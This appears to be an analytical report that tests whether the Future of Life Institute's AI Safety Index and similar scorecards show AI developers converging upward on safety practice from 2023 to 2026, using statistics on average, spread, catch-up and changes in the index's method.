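# Do External Safety Ratings Show AI Developers Converging Upward? The Evidence from 2023 to 2026

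## What upward convergence means and how ratings could show it

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating in which an outside body compares several AI developers on how they test their models, guard them against misuse and report on both. The first scorecards came out in 2023, and several have since appeared in more than one edition. They mainly rate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others in the United States, China and Europe. Most of these companies' safety practices began voluntarily, and the laws that now require some of them are recent, so the practices depend a good deal on how the companies influence one another. The scorecards cover enough years to test one well-known account of that influence against numbers.

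On that account, a careful company at the frontier adopts a safety practice and stays competitive, which shows that the practice is feasible. Its rivals can no longer call it unworkable, so they adopt something similar and standards rise across the industry. Anthropic has made this claim most explicitly. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and wrote in an early version that it hoped the policy would be a "prototype for other companies". In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described the intended effect as a "race to the top", in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". It concluded that this part of the plan had worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

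That is a company's assessment of its own influence, and the two followers it names are its closest peers. Anthropic also conceded that, although it could implement its current safeguards alone at reasonable cost, the ones it had sketched for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. If so, companies should be more likely to follow a leader's example when the practice is less expensive.

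Sceptics expect competition to push the other way. The Future of Life Institute grades companies because competitive pressure may reward profit over safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helps to grade companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), described the record up to mid-2026 when the index was released. He said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments.

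A third possibility, besides a race up or a race down, is that the leading firms improve and the others don't follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the gap between firms was widening, with a few motivated companies adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards.

### Safety frameworks and the bodies that grade them

Anthropic hoped other developers would copy its practice of publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. For instance, one threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy biological or chemical weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

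METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) tracks the adoption of these policies, an idea the research nonprofit introduced in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. By that count the practice has spread, but the policies differ in content. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full capability. A count of published policies would miss these differences, which is why graded ratings should be used instead.

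The main bodies that grade developers are these:

- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has scored developers since 2023 on how much they disclose about their models.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded safety practices since November 2024. It began with six companies and covered nine by July 2026.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has rated companies' risk management since 2024.
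- Other researchers have scored companies on the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul. An early review by the Leverhulme Centre in Britain compared company policies, and the think tank IAPS built on it with a closer reading of Anthropic's.

Ratings of models differ from ratings of developers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer could do well on such a test without having a plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous, or could have a plan and do poorly on the test.

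Developer scorecards are awkward evidence because they are meant to change the practices they measure. The Future of Life Institute says it makes practices comparable to create reputational pressure. If scores rise, the scorecard itself may be a cause.

### The average and the spread

"Convergence" only means becoming more alike, which companies can do by all getting worse. "Upward convergence", a more useful term, comes from European social policy. A literature search for *Upward convergence in the EU* (Mascherini, Bisello and colleagues, 2018), a study for the EU agency Eurofound, found more than 30,000 articles on convergence, 13 of them on upward convergence and none with a formal definition. The study therefore defines upward convergence as occurring between two dates if the average moves towards a desired target and the disparities between members shrink. The strict version also requires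 every member to improve.

Between 2002 and 2016, the average share of early school-leavers in EU countries fell from above 17% to 10.7%, and the differences between countries narrowed. This was upward convergence, but not the strict kind, because the rate rose in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. For AI developers, the target is the top of the grading scale, so the test depends on what the graders consider good practice.

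For the disparities, the natural measure is the standard deviation, here called the spread. If $x_{i,t}$ is the score of company $i$ in edition $t$, $\mu_t$ the average score and $n$ the number of companies, then

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{i,t}-\mu_t)^2}$$

Dividing by $n$ rather than $n-1$ is correct when the companies in the calculation are the whole group of interest, not a sample. Upward convergence then means that the mean rises ($\mu_1 > \mu_0$) and the standard deviation falls ($\sigma_1 < \sigma_0$) between the earlier edition (0) and the later one (1).

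Some studies divide the spread by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation. Mascherini and colleagues warn that this is a poor measure of convergence because a rising average alone can lower it. If three companies score 1, 2 and 3 and each gains one point, the distances between them stay the same, but the coefficient of variation drops from 0.41 to 0.27.

The comparison should also include only companies rated in every edition being compared. DeepSeek and Mistral each entered the Future of Life Institute's index in last place, and a newcomer at the bottom lowers the average and usually widens the spread even if no company has changed its behaviour.

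### Catch-up

A second measure looks at who moved. Catch-up means that companies which start lower gain more than companies which start higher, and the usual test is a regression of each company's change in score on its starting score:

$$x_{i,1}-x_{i,0} = \alpha + \beta\,x_{i,0} + \varepsilon_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ is common to all companies, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of a company's change that its starting score does not explain. A negative $\beta$ indicates catch-up. If $\beta$ is −0.4, a company that started one point lower gained on average 0.4 points more. (Economists usually run this on logarithms, since they study growth rates. Grades on a fixed scale can include zero, which has no logarithm, so plain differences are safer.)

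The table uses an invented example to show how the measures behave together. Companies A, B and C receive scores from 0 to 4 in a first edition, and the lower rows give four alternative second editions.

| Edition | A | B | C | Average | Spread | Catch-up slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.82 | |
| Upward convergence | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 0.49 | −0.4 |
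| Rise with a widening gap | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.53 | 1.09 | +0.2 |
| Downward convergence | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| Stagnation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.82 | −0.5 |

The race to the top predicts the upward-convergence row, where C gains a full point while A, the leader, barely moves. A race to the bottom would look like the downward-convergence row, where A loses its lead and nobody improves. The average rises almost as much in the widening-gap row as under upward convergence, so anyone who looked only at the average would count it as a success for the leader's example, even though C's rating has not changed.

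Downward convergence is arguably the worst outcome. Mascherini and colleagues rank it below even downward divergence, in which the average falls and the gaps widen, because wider gaps may at least mean that some members are holding up better than the rest.

The slope in the last column is the least reliable sign of upward convergence. It is most negative under downward convergence, where C appears to catch up only because A and B fall towards it. Under stagnation the slope is −0.5, more negative than under upward convergence, although A and B have only swapped places and the industry as a whole has not changed.

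A little algebra explains how that can happen. Rearranging the regression gives the later score as $\alpha+(1+\beta)x_{i,0}+\varepsilon_i$, so that

$$\sigma_1^2 = (1+\beta)^2\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the spread of the unexplained changes. A slope between −1 and 0 shrinks the first term. New and unrelated movements, in the second term, can put all of the lost spread back, and under stagnation they do. Catch-up of this kind is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising spread.

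### Galton's fallacy

A worse problem is that a negative slope can appear when no company has changed. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that the sons of very tall fathers tend to be shorter than their fathers. This does not show that men are becoming more alike in height, because the fathers of very tall sons also tend to be shorter than their sons. Any extreme measurement is probably extreme partly by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

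Scores from expert panels contain luck of this sort. One reviewer is harsh, a company's survey response arrives late, a scandal breaks the week before grading. Suppose each company has a true quality that never changes, and each edition adds an independent error. Companies with unlucky first scores will then tend to rise and lucky ones to fall, and the expected slope is

$$\beta = -\frac{\sigma_{error}^2}{\sigma_{true}^2+\sigma_{error}^2}$$

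If true quality has a spread of 0.6 points and the error a spread of 0.3, the slope is −0.2. Every gap then seems to shrink by one fifth, even though no developer has changed anything.

Economists have fallen for this repeatedly. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, recalled that the statistician Harold Hotelling had caught the error in 1933, in a book purporting to show that businesses were converging in size. Friedman then found it again in new work on 16 industrialised countries. Plotted against productivity in 1950, growth up to 1979 was clearly faster in the countries that had started behind. Friedman plotted the same growth against productivity in 1979. Japan and the United States still fitted the story, but the other fourteen countries showed essentially no correlation. (Friedman thought the countries had in fact converged. The complaint was about the evidence.)

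Quah's *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993) went further and proved that slopes of any sign are consistent with a distribution of incomes that never changes. Its more direct methods pointed to divergence between countries. Bliss's *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence* (1999) observed that Quah's point differed slightly from Friedman's, and rejected Friedman's suggestion that a regression on final levels would do better. Cannon and Duck's *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence* (2000) showed that Bliss was wrong to reject it.

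Friedman's suggestion is worth having, because it gives a cheap check. Write the earlier score as the later score minus the change $\Delta$. Then

$$\sigma_0^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(\Delta, x_1)$$

If companies with higher final scores tended to gain less, the covariance between gains and final scores is negative, which is possible only if scores were more spread out at the start. A negative slope in a regression of gains on final scores therefore guarantees that the spread fell, but a negative slope on starting scores does not.

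Hotelling's own "real test" was simpler: a consistent fall in the variance among the individual firms. That makes the spread the main evidence and catch-up a description of which companies produced the change. As the economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman, this test works only if the measurement error is about the same at both dates. In the example above, halving the error from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut the measured spread from 0.67 to 0.62 with true quality fixed. Adding reviewers or gathering better evidence between editions of a scorecard could therefore make scores converge slightly even if the companies' true quality did not, so a small fall in spread deserves little weight when the method has changed.

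### Convergence within a group

A single figure for the whole industry can also obscure opposite changes within it. In the widening-gap row of the table, the distance between A and B shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, while the distance between B and C grows from 1.0 to 2.2. A and B have converged, but C is now further from both. The result also depends on the measure used. The summed distance of B and C from the leader falls from 3.0 to 2.6, which would indicate convergence, but the standard deviation rises, which indicates divergence.

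Economists call such clusters convergence clubs. In the version that Mascherini and colleagues describe, members with similar starting conditions approach one another, forming a strong club and a weak club, and moving between the two is nearly impossible. AI developers could plausibly divide in a similar way. Companies with a published safety framework have something to revise and compare, whereas the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none. A leader's example might therefore influence other companies in its club but not those outside it.

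The test is to compute the spread of scores within each group as well as across all companies. Among six companies, two or three will nearly always have scores that moved closer by chance, so an analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the changes will nearly always find one that appears to converge. The groups should therefore be based on something other than the score changes, such as whether a company had a framework at the start.

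## How the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, and what changed between editions

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the natural place to start testing for upward convergence because it covers safety practice broadly, scores each company numerically, and has come out in four editions: December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Only companies graded in every edition can be compared across the whole period. This report calls them the fixed six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (later Z.ai). The comparison also assumes that a given score means about the same in each edition, which is a fair assumption for the last three editions but a poor one for the first.

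### Who runs the index

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues openly for regulation. On the institute's page for the July 2025 edition, he said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards like those for medicine, food and aircraft. In Fortune's (2025) report on the next edition, he again blamed a lack of regulation.

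In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Two months later it made endorsement of that statement one of the ten information-sharing indicators it uses to compare companies. Another is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. So two of the ten indicators measure how a company responds to the institute itself.

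Although the Future of Life Institute expects voluntary safety to fail, its influence on the scores is indirect. It chooses the companies, indicators and evidence, but outside volunteers assign the grades. These reviewers are mostly academics in machine learning or AI governance, whom the institute selects for expertise and an absence of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and the reviewers' assessments cover the companies' lobbying. A constant bias towards low grades would have little effect on a test of convergence because it would lower the grades in every edition alike, so changes of method are a greater danger to the test.

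### From evidence to a score

The *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, covered the companies that the Future of Life Institute expected to build the most powerful models by 2025, plus Zhipu AI so that China was represented. The institute has since chosen companies by how well their models perform, using a public leaderboard for the last two editions, but it makes exceptions. Meta had no model at the frontier in late 2025, and the fixed six would be five if the institute had not kept it for "one additional iteration". The institute made the same exception for DeepSeek in 2026, and it added Mistral because it now wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

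The institute's staff then gather evidence up to a cut-off date. Most of it is public: model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's abilities and tests), research papers, company policies, testimony, press reports and benchmark results. The institute also surveys the companies about matters they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing before release and internal use of new models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July 2026 grades as based largely on public material, with survey answers from five of the nine companies.

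All this goes into grading sheets, one for each of six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Current harms covers benchmark results, watermarking and privacy, among other things.
- Safety frameworks covers the companies' published policies.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and whistleblowing.
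- Information sharing covers what a company discloses and, in recent editions, how it engages with regulation.

Reviewers grade each company from A+ to F in the domains they know well. The standards are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A. In the 2024 risk assessment domain, for example, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant the assessments were insufficient to gauge the risk.

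The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. In July 2025, one reviewer grading safety frameworks emphasized risk treatment and governance, because without someone who has the power to act "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Another reviewer could give the most weight to thresholds when grading the same evidence.

To turn letters into numbers, the institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to D− at 0.7 and F at 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If $g_{r,i,d}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gives company $i$ in domain $d$, and $R_d$ reviewers graded that domain, the company's overall score is

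$$S_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{R_d}\sum_{r=1}^{R_d} g_{r,i,d}\right)$$

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic scores of 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7 in six domains. The unweighted average of these scores is 2.64, the same as the published overall score.

The domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so an indicator's weight depends on its domain. If a reviewer treats all indicators in a domain alike, each of the four on safety frameworks counts for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for less than 2%. The scale is also uneven at the bottom. A C and a C+ are 0.3 points apart, but a D− and an F are 0.7 apart, so disagreements between reviewers probably add more noise to the scores of weak companies.

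The noise in the grades is hard to estimate because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Nobody outside the institute can calculate how much the reviewers disagree, which would be the obvious basis for estimating the measurement error that produces Galton's fallacy.

### What changed between editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
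| Companies | 6 | 7 (DeepSeek added) | 8 (Alibaba Cloud added) | 9 (Mistral added) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers who joined | | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng | Robert Trager |
| Reviewers who left | | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh | | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman |
| Safety tests of models | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Scale's SEAL leaderboard, Gray Swan's jailbreaking arena | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, HELM Safety, a UK AI Security Institute challenge, Cisco's security tests | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, HELM Safety, Center for AI Safety benchmarks | As in December 2025 |
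| Other new indicators | | Several, including system prompts and incident reporting | EU code of practice, Seoul commitments, superintelligence statement | Safety incidents, military use |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered | xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

The Future of Life Institute's full July 2025 report lists 33 indicators. However, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of that edition, gives 34, and the institute repeated that figure in December.

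In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that it was holding its indicators "largely stable across iterations" and could therefore track how each company's practices evolve. That is accurate for the latest edition, which kept all 35 earlier indicators and added two. It is also fairly accurate for the change between July and December 2025, when the institute kept 31 of 33 indicators and added four.

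The statement does not hold between the first edition and the second. Only about 15 to 20 of the 33 indicators in July 2025 have a recognisable counterpart among the 42 in December 2024, depending on how strictly they are matched. The institute dropped indicators on carbon offsets, boards of directors, mission statements and terms of service, among others. It split one indicator on whistleblowing into three, and replaced eight indicators on safety frameworks with four based on the work of SaferAI. One of the eight covered the conditions under which a company would pause. Any trend that begins in December 2024 therefore reflects both changes in the companies and the redesign of the index.

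Military use was not entirely new in 2026, although the institute presents it as new. The first edition had an indicator on military, warfare and intelligence applications, but the next two did not. In 2026 the institute recorded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all reversed their bans on military work, but by its own account the reviewers explicitly considered this only for Anthropic.

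#### Small changes with visible effects

In December 2025 the institute replaced the UK and Cisco tests, which it could not repeat on newly released models, with benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, could run on the latest ones. In July reviewers had singled out DeepSeek for its high failure rates under attack. DeepSeek's score for current harms rose from 0.85 in July to 1.67 in December, although the institute named R1 as its flagship model both times. A Chinese labelling standard that reviewers praised may explain part of the rise, but dropping the two tests probably contributed too.

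Lobbying is a clearer case. In July 2025 it belonged to governance, where reviewers gave it significant weight, and in December the institute moved it to information sharing. Anthropic and xAI had gained from supporting regulation, and their governance scores fell, Anthropic's from 3.70 to 2.82 and xAI's from 1.85 to 1.20. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lost marks for lobbying against regulation, and their scores rose by 0.84, 0.80 and 0.43. Moving the indicator would have shifted all five scores in these directions even if no company had changed its conduct. It may not explain all of the change, because OpenAI also settled its new corporate structure and Google DeepMind disclosed details of its whistleblowing policy. The governance gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind shrank from 2.7 points to 1.0, but it would be a mistake to read that as convergence in governance. The move affects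 the overall score less, because lobbying still counts under information sharing, though as one of ten indicators instead of one of five.

The December 2025 edition also gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation, which the institute introduced to reduce bias against Chinese companies. Zhipu AI's score rose by 0.50 points and DeepSeek's by 0.65, the largest rises in that edition. Some of this increase probably came from correcting the grading. Both scores then fell in 2026, when reviewers had a similar briefing, so the briefing cannot explain all the changes in the two companies' scores.

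Only four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Revanur and Stuart Russell) served on all four panels. Because reviewers choose their own weights, a new reviewer also brings new weights. This matters least between the last two editions, which shared six of their seven reviewers.

### Survey answers and scores

In five cases, a company in the fixed six started or stopped answering the survey from one edition to the next. In the first edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material that was already public, and OpenAI declined to take part, so all four count here as not answering.

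| Company | Edition | Change | Previous score | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Started answering | 1.32 | 2.10 | +0.78 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Started answering | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | Started answering | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 |
| Meta | July 2026 | Started answering | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | July 2026 | Stopped answering | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |

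Every company that started answering the survey scored higher, and the one that stopped scored lower. In the 13 cases where a company's participation did not change between editions, its score rose seven times and fell six times. Participation is therefore associated with score changes, but there are several reasons to doubt that the survey caused them.

Zhipu AI answered every time, and its score fell by 0.49, rose by 0.50 and fell by 0.24, so scores can move that much without a change in participation. In December 2025 the two companies that started answering gained 0.18 points on average, and the four whose participation had not changed gained 0.17. OpenAI's jump in July 2025 is the largest in the table, and close to half of it came from a rise of 2.12 points in information sharing. Anthropic rose by 2.07 in the same domain without answering, which suggests that most of OpenAI's rise there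 came from the redesign of the domain.

The first edition had an explicit penalty: a company that did not engage with the survey lost "one grade step" in the transparency domain. If that means the distance from C+ to C, the penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05 points. If it means a whole letter, as the institute's wording elsewhere in that edition suggests, it lowered the score by about 0.17. From July 2025 an ordinary indicator replaced the penalty. It was one of ten equally weighted indicators, so it could change the overall score by at most 0.07, far less than the scores of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI changed.

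A survey could have a larger effect by giving reviewers facts they would otherwise lack. This probably helped Google DeepMind, which had no public whistleblowing policy in December 2025 but got the best assessment of any company for the policy it described in its survey answers. Its risk assessment score also rose by 0.88 points, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was its flagship model in both editions, but its information sharing score fell by 0.72. Its largest gain, 0.95, was in safety frameworks, where it had published an expanded framework that reviewers could read without the survey.

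Meta's rise also has competing explanations. Meta shared details of its whistleblowing policy through the survey, and its governance grade went from D to D+. But the company also published a fuller safety framework and ran more evaluations, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

xAI's grades fell most in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D. Its survey answers in the December 2025 edition had described who oversaw whistleblowing and how it protected people who reported problems, so not answering the survey in 2026 may well have lowered its grades. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team in 2026. A company that cares less about safety might both deserve a lower grade and stop answering surveys about it, and companies with more to show should be more willing to answer. With five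 cases and other changes happening at the same time, the scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How rounding misleads

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's July scorecard shows this as a fall from C+ to C, but the results chapter of the same report lists the 2.28 as a C+.

The published scores show that each company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. A C+ is worth 2.3, so a score of 2.28 earns a C. Rounding to the nearest letter would have made it a C+ and left OpenAI's grade unchanged.

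A fall of 0.03 is very small. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them marks a company down from C+ to C, the overall score drops by 0.01, so three such decisions are enough to produce OpenAI's downgrade. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but the company kept its C with no arrow.

The rule also affects the institute's repeated finding that no company has scored above a C+. Anthropic's scores of 2.67 and 2.66 were 0.03 and 0.04 short of a B−, closer to that grade than to the bottom of the C+ range. Numerical scores therefore measure change better than letter grades do. The July 2026 edition gives a numerical score for the overall result but only letters for the six domains, so precise comparisons within domains are possible only up to December 2025.

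### The limitations that the institute states

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend on what companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledged in July 2025 that this makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. For instance, it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. It also cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The reliance on disclosure is the most serious limitation for a test of convergence, because a company can raise its score by describing an old practice for the first time.

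The same edition called the method "rather Western-centric". It rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies that already face regulation also have less reason to regulate themselves. The later briefings on Chinese law partly address this, but how Z.ai compares with the other five companies is still less certain than how those five compare with one another.

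In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added a warning that benchmarks and documented incidents miss much of the current harm AI may do, including to users' mental health and independence of thought. It said good benchmark results should therefore be treated as a minimum standard. In all three editions since July 2025, the institute has acknowledged that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. It also concedes that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with grading consistently.

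All of these limitations concern the grades within a single edition. The institute promotes the index as a way to track change, but it gives no similar warning about comparing scores between editions. Because it publishes the full grading sheets, this problem could be partly fixed by having one panel grade the evidence from all four editions on the same indicators, without being told the original grades.

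## What the Future of Life Institute's grades show from 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and July 2026, the average score of the fixed six rose from 1.25 to 1.63 out of 4.3. Their scores also moved further apart, so the Future of Life Institute's index does not show upward convergence. Most of the increase in both the average and the spread came between the first two editions, when the institute redesigned the index. Changes since July 2025 have not clearly exceeded what disagreement among reviewers could explain.

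The table gives every overall score. In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the July 2026 edition as its latest. That edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so its scores do not reflect anything companies have done since.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.53 |
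| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.46 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.67 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 | |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 | |
| Average, fixed six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 | +0.38 |
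| Spread, fixed six | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 | +0.24 |
| Average, all rated companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 | +0.02 |

### Average, spread and catch-up

The six scores add up to 7.51 in the first edition and 9.80 in the last, and dividing by six gives the two averages. The spreads, with the companies in the order of the table, are:

$$\sigma_{2024}=\sqrt{\frac{0.88^2+0.07^2+0.30^2+0.60^2+0.14^2+0.50^2}{6}}=0.50$$

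$$\sigma_{2026}=\sqrt{\frac{1.03^2+0.65^2+0.38^2+0.31^2+0.75^2+0.98^2}{6}}=0.74$$

The average rose and the spread grew by almost half, which is the pattern of a rise with a widening gap.

The catch-up slope also has the wrong sign for the race to the top. Multiplying each company's starting distance from the average by its later change and adding up the products gives 0.348. Dividing by the sum of the squared starting distances gives

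$$\beta=\frac{0.348}{1.499}=+0.23$$

A company that started one point higher therefore gained about 0.23 points more. Galton's fallacy cannot explain this result, because it biases the slope downward. But with only six companies, the estimate is imprecise. The standard error is 0.40, and the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.9 to +1.3, includes both strong catch-up and strong divergence. Dropping Meta raises the slope to +0.52, and dropping xAI lowers it to +0.05. I conclude only that there is no evidence of catch-up.

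The redesign matters more than the small sample because 0.32 of the 0.38-point rise in the average, and about three quarters of the increase in spread, came between December 2024 and July 2025. From July 2025 to July 2026, the average rose by 0.07, the spread rose by 0.06, and the catch-up slope was −0.01.

One interval meets the definition of upward convergence. Between July and December 2025, the average rose from 1.57 to 1.74 while the spread fell from 0.68 to 0.64. The spread fell only because Z.ai gained half a point, in the first edition for which the institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation. Among the other five companies, the spread rose from 0.58 to 0.63 in that interval, and without Z.ai it rose at every other step too (0.54, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.72).

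### How large a change has to be

With individual grades secret, any estimate of the noise has to start from an assumption about how much reviewers disagree. Suppose a typical reviewer's grade lies $s$ points from the average that a very large panel would give, and $R$ reviewers grade each domain. If these errors are independent, the overall score has an error of about $s/\sqrt{6R}$, because it averages $R$ grades in each of six domains. A change between two editions contains two such errors, so it exceeds the noise at the usual 95% level only if it is larger than

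$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{6R}}$$

With five reviewers per domain and $s=0.7$ (the distance between a B and a C+), the threshold is 0.35 points. It would be 0.25 points if $s$ were 0.5, and 0.5 points if $s$ were 1.0.

The errors are probably not fully independent. A reviewer who distrusts one company may mark it down in every domain, which would make the threshold too low. But if the same reviewer also grades the next edition, much of the effect cancels out when the two editions are compared.

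The top three companies' scores moved by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points between the last two editions, which would be surprising if the noise were much larger than assumed. Scores near the bottom look less stable. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's have each risen and fallen by about half a point or more, although neither company published a safety framework in that time. For companies like these, I would not read much into a change of less than half a point.

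Averaging over six companies reduces the noise further. On the same assumptions, both the average and the spread of the fixed six have to change by about 0.15. (A panel that became stricter with everyone could still move the average by more.) These thresholds leave few clear results:

- From the first edition to the last, the rises of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exceed 0.35, and the falls of Z.ai and xAI do not. The increase in spread also exceeds its threshold, but the redesign may account for part of all these changes.
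- From July 2025 to July 2026, when the method was more stable, only xAI's fall of 0.58 exceeds the threshold for a single company. The changes in the average and the spread are both well below 0.15.

### The top three and the other three

The overall spread combines differences within the top three companies, differences within the other three, and the distance between the two groups. The groups need to be defined independently of how scores later changed, so they are based on the first edition's grades for safety frameworks. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind low but passing grades, and gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI an F.

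| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three, average | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Top three, spread | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Other three, average | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Other three, spread | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Distance between the averages | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

When two groups are the same size, their combined variance (the square of the spread) equals the square of half the gap between their averages plus the average variance within the groups. In 2024 this was 0.172 + 0.078 = 0.250, and in 2026 it was 0.467 + 0.074 = 0.541. The variance within the groups hardly changed, so the entire increase came from the wider gap between their averages.

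Random error is unlikely to explain that. The top three companies also scored highest in the first edition, so any luck in those first scores should have narrowed the gap between the groups afterwards. The gap also grew at every step if Z.ai is left out. But it has grown by only 0.17 points since July 2025, and a difference between two three-company averages would have to change by about 0.3 points to exceed the noise.

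The top three companies' scores fit the race to the top better. All three companies improved and the spread fell, which is upward convergence even in the strict version. But the spread fell by only 0.07 points, which is small for a group of three, and the fall depends entirely on OpenAI. OpenAI cut its gap to Anthropic, the leader, by about half, from 0.81 points in the first edition to 0.38 in the last, while Google DeepMind's gap grew from 0.58 to 0.65.

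Anthropic's score has been flat since July 2025, at 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. Over the same year, OpenAI gained 0.18 points and Google DeepMind gained 0.25. If this continued, both would catch up with Anthropic because it had stopped improving. That is not quite what Anthropic meant by a race to the top, although its rivals would still be safer than before.

Meta is the exception among the other three. It started last, gained more than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and is the only one of the fixed six whose score rose in every edition. It was still 0.69 points below Google DeepMind in July 2026.

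### Was the gap widening in 2025?

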